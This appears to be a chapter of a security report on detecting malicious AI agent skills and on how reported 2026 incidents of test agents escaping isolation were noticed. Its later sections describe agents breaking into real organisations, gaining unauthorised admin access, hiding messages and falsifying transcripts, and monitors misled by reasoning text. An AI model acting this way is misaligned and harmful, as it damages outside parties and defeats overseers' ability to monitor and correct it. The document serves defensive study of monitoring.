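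The person's request is more useful because it defines the authorised work. If the developer asked for release notes, deleting old branches of the code was not part of the job, however normal the command looks. But an upload of the keys to an outsider's account on the approved code-hosting service could match a legitimate release in timing, command and destination address, and only the receiving account or the contents would reveal the difference.

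## Combining signals and setting alarm thresholds

Scanner alerts, sandbox records and kernel events about the release-notes skill must inform a single decision to install it, reject it or ask someone to review it. More evidence doesn't always improve that decision. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave one reasoning system different evidence about the same 140 skills, one kind of evidence cut the number of malicious skills the system caught by almost half.

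### One reasoning system, four sets of evidence

In this system of language models, a planner assigns questions to workers, and an evaluator weighs their findings and gives a verdict. It could read the skill's contents in every configuration. The researchers varied only whether it also received findings from static rules, records from a sandbox run, or both.

| Evidence besides the skill's contents | Malicious flagged (of 80) | Recall | Benign flagged (of 60) |
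|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 0.68 | 21 |
| Static findings | 28 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Runtime evidence | 63 | 0.79 | 5 |
| Both | 68 | 0.85 | 5 |

With static findings, the system flagged 18 fewer benign skills but also 26 fewer malicious ones. Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test why. Attacks written in prose may have triggered no serious alert, and the models may have treated the absence of one as evidence of safety. The system may also have read less of each skill, since the median time for a verdict fell from 320 seconds to 95. Reading less can't be the whole explanation, though, because runtime evidence shortened the time just as much and recall went up.

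Once the system had runtime evidence, adding the same static findings helped it catch five more malicious skills, without losing any earlier detections or raising new false alarms. These findings had reduced detections by 26 when the system lacked runtime evidence, so a team that tried each signal separately and dropped any that lowered recall would have dropped them. It makes more sense to test a signal by adding it to the evidence it will be used with.

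The gain of five could be luck. Each configuration judged each skill only once, and a language model's verdict can vary between runs. If five verdicts had changed at random, all five would have changed in the same direction one time in 16. Runtime evidence had a much larger effect, mostly by cutting false alarms from 21 to 5.

### Scoring what happened above what someone intended

The instructions for the sandbox run told the test agent to skip unsafe steps and record what it had skipped. Many of the records therefore describe harm that never took place, and the system needs a way to compare them with real events. It gives each suspicious pattern a severity of 40, 70 or 100, then multiplies that by a factor for the quality of the evidence. These are the main categories:

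| Evidence | Factor | Limit on the result |
|---|---|---|
| A security-related statement with no source in the skill's files | 0.45 | At most 25 |
| An unexecuted intention with weak support | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| An intention traced to a specific line, command or path | 0.70 | None |
| A dangerous step in the skill's files that the sandbox run blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 |
| An action observed during the run | 1.00 | None |
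| An observed action that several independent records confirm | 1.15 | None |

The scores then combine as follows, up to a maximum of 100:

*total = strongest pattern + 0.1 × (sum of the other patterns) + bonus*

The bonus is at most 15 and rewards evidence from independent sources. A total of 35 or more counts as malicious.

Suppose the pattern is an upload of the credentials file, with severity 100. If the test agent only mentions such an upload, the score is 45, which the limit reduces to 25, so the skill passes. If SKILL.md contains an instruction to upload the file and the agent doesn't follow it, the score is 85. If the upload happens, the score is 100.

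The sandbox prevented the step, so the system can't require a completed step before assigning a score as high as 85. Truong-Le and colleagues set these numbers by hand and didn't measure how much the results depend on them.

The evaluator can also overrule the score. A skill called `research-lookup` scored 27.5, below the threshold, but the evaluator judged it malicious and gave it a final score of 92. Its documentation includes instructions to install a vendor's tool by downloading and running a script, and its code sends a key to an outside service to log in. In the system's report, one finding classified the installation command as benign and another classified it as remote code execution. Adding static findings to the runtime evidence didn't prevent such false alarms, since the same five occurred with and without them.

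### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Malicious skills are far rarer in a real registry than among these 140, so an alarm there is less likely to be correct. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive outnumber the sick.

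Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

*precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)*

The table applies three measured sets of error rates to a hypothetical registry of 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, about the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The last column assumes that a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm.

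| System | Recall and false positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Review hours per malicious skill found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner, default settings | 0.91 and 0.55 | 146 | About 55,000 | 0.3% | 63 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, both kinds of evidence | 0.85 and 0.08 | 136 | About 8,300 | 1.6% | 10 |
| SkillDetonate | 0.87 and 0.02 | 139 | About 2,000 | 6.5% | 2.6 |

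The table can't be used to rank the systems, because they weren't all tested on the same skills. Cisco's scanner and the combined system were tested on the same 140, but Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on others, and its two rates come from different collections. The figure of 8,300 false alarms is very rough, because five false alarms in 60 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 18%, or between 3,600 and 18,000 false alarms.

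Catching every malicious skill would raise SkillDetonate's precision only from 6.5% to 7.4%, while halving its false positive rate would raise it to 12%. For half its alarms to be correct, it could raise only 139 false alarms alongside the 139 correct ones, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.14%.

By the same calculation, static findings look more useful in the registry than on the test set, where they seemed to do more harm than good because recall fell so far. With skill contents alone, the system would raise about 35,000 false alarms in the registry, and 0.3% of its alarms would be right. With static findings, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and 1.1% of its alarms would be right. It would also miss about 50 more malicious skills, so whether adding static findings is an improvement depends on how many alarms people can review.

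Aiming for half of all warnings to be true may be too low a target. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, mills and ships suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Nobody had run similar experiments in computer security at the time, so applying this finding to security staff was a conjecture. He also thought that security staff would learn to ignore an alarm whose warnings were mostly false, even if there were few enough to check them all.

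If a small team considers 50 skills a year, a detector with a 2% false positive rate would raise about one false alarm a year, which is easy to investigate. But there is only an 8% chance that at least one of the 50 is malicious, so the team could go years without a correct alarm.

SkillDetonate's precision is higher if malicious skills are more common than Liu and colleagues could confirm. If all the disputed dormant cases from their hand review were real, about 4% of skills would be malicious and precision would be about 64%. The base rate is probably the least certain number in the calculation.

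Sensors on a running agent have a harder task than skill scanners because they check many more items. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A false positive rate of 0.1% gives about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of alarms are correct even if the detector catches both intrusions. For two thirds of alarms to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about 0.001%.

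### Why 60 benign skills can't demonstrate 0.14%

With 60 benign skills, the lowest measurable rate above zero is one in 60, or 1.7%, already 12 times the target. A perfect result doesn't settle the matter either. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent benign skills is:

*(1 − f)ⁿ*

A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% has a 55% chance of raising no false alarms on 60 benign skills, yet it would raise about 1,000 in the registry. A clean result on the test is less than 5% likely only if the true rate is above 4.9%. To rule out rates above 0.14% with the same confidence, a team would need to test about 2,140 benign skills with no false alarms. With one false alarm, it would need about 3,400.

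A larger published test has the same limitation. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms on 270 benign skills, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 1.4%, ten times the target. The researchers also generated those skills to contain nothing malicious, and they acknowledge that real skills, which routinely start other programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

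Measuring the share of a registry's skills that a detector flags is a less laborious way to check its precision, and it requires no labels. Because nearly all real skills are benign, this share is close to the detector's false positive rate. A detector whose alarms are half right would flag about 0.28% of the registry. Chen and colleagues flagged 1.75% of 138,133 real skills, so if 0.16% of those skills were malicious, at most 9% of the flags could be right. The check can rule out high precision but can't establish it, since a detector could flag very few skills and still choose the wrong ones.

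The same check can correct a threshold. Truong-Le and colleagues chose their scanners' alert thresholds on a development set that was 57% malicious, where an extra false alarm matters little compared with an extra detection. A team that adopts such a threshold should count how many ordinary skills the threshold flags before turning the alarm on.

### A sandbox for every skill, or a scanner first

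In Ji and colleagues' tests, Cisco's scanner took 21 seconds per skill and SkillDetonate took 153. If the scanner runs first and a share *s* of skills goes on to the sandbox, the average time per skill is:

*21 + 153 × s seconds*

This beats 153 seconds as long as the scanner flags fewer than 86% of skills. How much it saves depends on the flag rate, and the two tests of Cisco's scanner disagree widely about that. These are the times for the registry of 100,000 skills on one machine:

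| Arrangement | Scanning | Sandbox runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for every skill | None | 177 days | 177 days |
| Scanner first, 55% of benign skills flagged | 24 days | 98 days | 122 days |
| Scanner first, 2% of benign skills flagged | 24 days | 4 days | 28 days |

A registry could feasibly run everything it hosts in a sandbox, since a hundred machines would finish in under two days. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites projects that ran marketplace software at a similar scale (30,801 voice-assistant skills and 48,332 browser extensions). It contrasts its own method, which ran a sample of agent skills in a sandbox without scanning them first, with studies that ran only skills selected by an earlier analysis. Liu and colleagues ran 4.4% of their collection, and their whole procedure took about 72 hours on one large server.

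The drawback of scanning first is that the sandbox never runs the skills the scanner misses, so combined recall can't exceed the scanner's. When Ji and colleagues rewrote malicious skills to look harmless, the scanner caught 10.1% of them, so at most 16 of 160 such skills would reach the sandbox. If all 160 ran, SkillDetonate would catch about 134 at its measured rate. Chen and colleagues' scanner missed every skill that destroys files, so if it ran first, none of those skills would reach the sandbox.

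A registry can get most of the speed without this loss by using the scanner to order the queue. Suspicious skills run first, and the rest run as machines become free. For the team that considers 50 skills a year, the choice barely matters, because running all of them takes about two hours.

### When two alarms are better than one

It's tempting to multiply the error rates of two detectors. Bayes' rule makes this easy when we write it in odds:

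*odds after an alarm = odds before × (recall / false positive rate)*

Before any alarm, the odds that a skill is malicious are 160 to 99,840, or 1 to 624. An alarm from SkillDetonate multiplies them by 0.87/0.02, which is 43.5. An alarm from Cisco's scanner at its default settings multiplies them by only 1.7. Alarms from both would multiply the odds by about 72 and raise precision to 10%, with 1,100 false alarms instead of the 2,000 from SkillDetonate alone.

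The multiplication assumes that the two detectors are *independent* among benign skills and also among malicious skills. Within each group, skills that trigger the scanner must be just as likely as the others to trigger the sandbox detector.

The assumption about benign skills is probably false. A credential manager, for example, can trigger both detectors by reading secrets. Of the 4,130 scanner-flagged skills that Liu and colleagues didn't confirm as malicious, 605 (15%) triggered a runtime indicator, and most of those were legitimate tools. At SkillDetonate's 2% rate, only about 83 would have triggered one. The two sandboxes used different criteria, so this comparison can't measure the dependence, but it suggests that the same benign skills trigger false alarms in both methods.

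If the overlap were complete, the scanner would also flag every false alarm from the sandbox. There would still be 2,000 false alarms, and the second detector would not improve precision. A team can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same few thousand ordinary skills and counting how many trigger both.

A second detector also adds less to recall when it catches many of the same cases as the first. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, pattern matching caught 250 of 270 malicious skills, and information-flow analysis caught none of the remaining 20. Both methods read the same files. Detectors that use different kinds of evidence, such as a skill's text and its effects, are more likely to make different mistakes.

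### A procedure for the release-notes team

The more time or disruption a response involves, the more evidence it should require. Suppose that reviewing an alarm takes ten minutes and recovering from stolen cloud keys takes 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. A review is then worthwhile if the chance of a real theft is above 10/6,000, or 0.17%. The chance for the scanner's alarms is 0.3%, so they are worth reviewing, but only if the reviewer can still recognise the attack after hundreds of false alarms. Automatic rejection needs much better evidence, because it can take away a useful tool without anyone checking.

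Chen and colleagues suggest automatically blocking skills with a static score of 45 or higher. About 0.3% of the real skills they scanned, or roughly 400, scored that high. Since most of the highest-scoring skills were legitimate security tools, the rule would probably block many more useful skills than malicious ones.

For the release-notes skill, the team could divide the work like this:

| Signal | Role | Response |
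|---|---|---|
| Files differ from the approved version | Blocks | Hold the skill until it has gone through a new scan and trial |
| Scanner alerts | Filter | Set the order of trials and choose the decoys; never clear or reject a skill |
| A decoy key leaves the sandbox | Confirms and blocks | Reject the skill, then have a person check the record |
| A dangerous step that the test agent skipped, or an unfinished trial | Unresolved | A person looks before installation |
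| A process in a live session opens the credentials file, then tries to reach an unapproved address | Blocks | Stop the connection and alert a person |
| A process opens the credentials file and nothing else happens | Logged | Keep the process, time and session |
| Reasoning text, or an activation probe that the team hasn't tested on its own sessions | Logged | Read during a review |

The decoy key can justify a rejection because its false positive rate should be tiny. Stopping a live connection needs less certainty, because a developer can approve the address and carry on if the skill was only fetching a template.

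Logged signals still matter because they can raise or lower suspicion about a later alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies instead. The rule about file access followed by a connection is similar, since the first event only puts the session on watch.

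Human review shouldn't depend on the system reporting that it's unsure. Truong-Le and colleagues' system passes a case to a human analyst if it is still unresolved after three rounds of reasoning. It passed on none of the 140 test skills, although it got 17 of them wrong. Disagreement between kinds of evidence is a more promising trigger. For example, the team could require a review whenever the final verdict is malicious but the runtime score is below its threshold, which would have sent `research-lookup` to a person.

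The opposite disagreement, where the scanner raises a serious alert but the trial shows nothing suspicious, also deserves review. The reviewer can check whether the trial supplied what the suspicious code was looking for and, if it didn't, repeat the trial with that included.

Finally, the team should limit alarms to a number that someone will read. If the live rule fires every day because the skill logs in to the code-hosting service through an unlisted address, the team should approve that address for that key. Raising the threshold until the alarm stops firing would also hide an upload to another address.

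## Which signals revealed the agent incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents that their developers were testing broke into real organisations' systems. Unlike benchmarks, the developers' reports show how long people took to notice a signal and what they did about it.

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find secret information. The exercises were supposed to have no internet access but did, and Claude attacked real organisations. In all of these tests, the developers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers get, to measure what the models could do.

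| Act | Date of the act | Who noticed, and when | Record that revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leave messages for one another in an internal software repository | From May 12 | An OpenAI team, around May 26 | Not stated | About 2 weeks |
| OpenAI agents gain administrator access to the repository | June 26 | OpenAI, July 5 | An outage and an alert, then inspection of the repository | 9 days |
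| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | Several security signals combined | Probably 2–4 days |
| The same break-in, traced to OpenAI | July 11–13 | OpenAI, July 20 | Stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's records | 9 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic, August | Transcripts | 6–8 months |
| Earliest of the breaches that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 | April | Anthropic, July 24 | Transcripts | About 3 months |
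| An internal Anthropic model breaks into a company's application | June | Anthropic, July 24 | Transcripts | 3–8 weeks |

Delays are measured from the start of the act. Hugging Face's delay is an estimate, because the company wrote on Thursday, July 16, only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Anthropic's July disclosure also includes a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 published, but gives no date for it. An agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal on June 18 came to light only in August, at least six weeks later.

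### How two companies found the same attack

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorts the company's security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and that correlating signals exposed the attack. The company doesn't name the signals, so the case supports combining records but doesn't show which ones to collect.

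Investigators then had language models analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own servers instead. A team that plans to investigate this way should test a model it can run itself before an incident.

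The log showed that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but Hugging Face still didn't know which model powered it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI traces its discovery to an alert on July 19 about unusual requests to the services that manage accounts and access rights. The requests came from later activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and nobody connected them with Hugging Face at first. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, and the companies made the connection by comparing records.

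### The warnings that came first

OpenAI had earlier signals. In late May, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. On June 27, a security tool reported that something was scanning the research network for open ports. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

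On July 5, after the repository had failed, responders found that agents had administrator access to it. The responders took the repository offline, replaced it and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

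The June 27 alert was correct and arrived within about a day, so better recall would not have helped. OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasoning, but scanning a network is normal for an agent in a hacking test, so they may not have been able to tell from the record alone that the agents had exceeded their authorization. They needed to compare the scan with the limits of the test.

Slow responses also gave the agents more time to act. The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to disable a sensor, but a longer delay would have given them more time to try.

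### Months of unread transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents from evidence that was already in the transcripts, and it notified the affected organisations on July 27.

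Before then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't say what share it sampled. Reviewers who read a random 5% of runs would have a 5% chance of reading the affected run if an incident happened in only one, and a 19% chance of reading at least one affected run if it happened in four. Three of Anthropic's four known incidents each happened in a single run.

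Sampling works much better when the behaviour is common. The UK's AI Security Institute reviewed 122 runs from its own tests and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. A random sample of 31 of those runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10.

Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

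The four incidents took place in seven runs, so nearly every selected transcript was a false alarm for breaches of this severity. That was acceptable because a model did the second reading. The second stage couldn't find anything the first had discarded. The same limit applies when a registry scans skills before running them.

### When reasoning text misleads the monitor

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents disclosed in July. These monitors included the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, which can refuse an action before it happens, and an offline monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards.

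| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer: actions refused | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with reasoning text: actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Incident flagged, share not given |
| Offline monitor, without reasoning text: actions flagged | About 50% | Not given | None |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the offline monitor to classify its actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The reasoning text had the opposite effect with the internal model, which eventually wrote that its target was real and described the harm it had caused. Without those statements, the monitor flagged nothing.

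A team could run the monitor both with and without reasoning text and investigate an alert from either. This would have caught everything in these three incidents. It would also raise more false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't report how often either version flags harmless sessions.

Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattack requests would have stopped all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. This makes them less useful for detecting such incidents, since they would presumably stop a properly isolated exercise too. Anthropic leaves them out of cyber tests because they flag so much.

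Reasoning text misled people as well. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It later withdrew that claim as too strong to base on the model's own statements. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The tool results were therefore better evidence of where the agent was than what the agent wrote about them.

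Tool records can be wrong too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. It found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, so that the command shown was not the command that ran. OpenAI maintains that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. These accounts could both be true if the logs accurately recorded what the agent requested while the computer did something else. A kernel record of the commands that ran would show any such difference.

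### What a check beforehand could have shown

All four Anthropic incidents had a fault that existed before the agent started. The prompt stated that the machines had no internet access, but they did. Reading the settings might not have been enough to catch this, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the setup. Trying to reach a public website from inside the environment would have shown that the machines were connected.

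A configuration check could have caught only part of OpenAI's problem. The agents were supposed to work separately, but OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the same repository. A reviewer could have noticed that this let them leave files for one another. But the agents reached the internet through software flaws that nobody knew about, so the network rules could have looked correct, and only runtime records could reveal the escape.

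In the UK institute's tests, the configuration was as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Only a record of the model's actions could therefore show that it had gone beyond its instructions.

Checking whether the tasks were solvable would also have been useful. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be solvable but very hard, but a team could still have marked them all in advance for closer monitoring, or removed them.

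Affected outsiders rarely raised the alarm. Hugging Face did, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. The security systems of PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published the malicious package, removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The removal limited the harm, but Anthropic still learned of the incident only from its own transcripts, weeks or months later.

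### Changes to monitoring

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of reasoning text to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Its monitors also examine tool actions and sequences of activity, so they can respond to a series of steps that look harmless individually. It is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and automatic tests of whether its controls work.

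The more important change may be that staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish that an alert is false within 30 minutes of receiving it. OpenAI wants monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. On June 27, the test continued despite unresolved questions. Under the new timetable, staff would have stopped the test by about 13:03 after the July 19 alert, before agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. If false alarms are common, staff will often pause harmless activity, and OpenAI doesn't say how common they are.

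OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans at length. But OpenAI improved its methods for reviewing reasoning text already knowing about this incident, and Wijk and colleagues didn't check the claim.

Anthropic's changes, announced on August 31, put more weight on stopping an action before it happens:

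- A new classifier watches for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of Anthropic's most advanced agents.
- Testing partners have to verify the isolation settings before every test and confirm that each task can be solved.
- Prompts have to say which systems are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if someone has left a connection open, while "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
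- Partners have to monitor reasoning, actions and network activity throughout a run, with a monitor that knows the scope of the exercise.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier reliably catches the behaviour in the company's known incidents, but Anthropic built the classifier in response to three of them. Anthropic's monitoring of training environments also had a problem like OpenAI's in June. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use.

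Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, possibly because the attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend.

### Incidents that left no usable record

These cases can't show how often each signal works. There are only a handful, nearly all from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and most of the details come from the companies responsible. OpenAI could redact what Wijk and colleagues published, but the researchers report that, except where they note it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They also say that their data lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and that to read the rest they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

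The cases are also a biased sample, because an incident that no signal caught can't appear in the table. Transcripts revealed all of Anthropic's incidents partly because Anthropic searched transcripts. Such a search will miss an agent whose transcript is lost, incomplete or false. Network logs could fill that gap by showing connections that no transcript explains. US Representative Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone collected or reviewed network logs from the test environments, and wrote on September 2 that the company had not answered (Casar, 2026).
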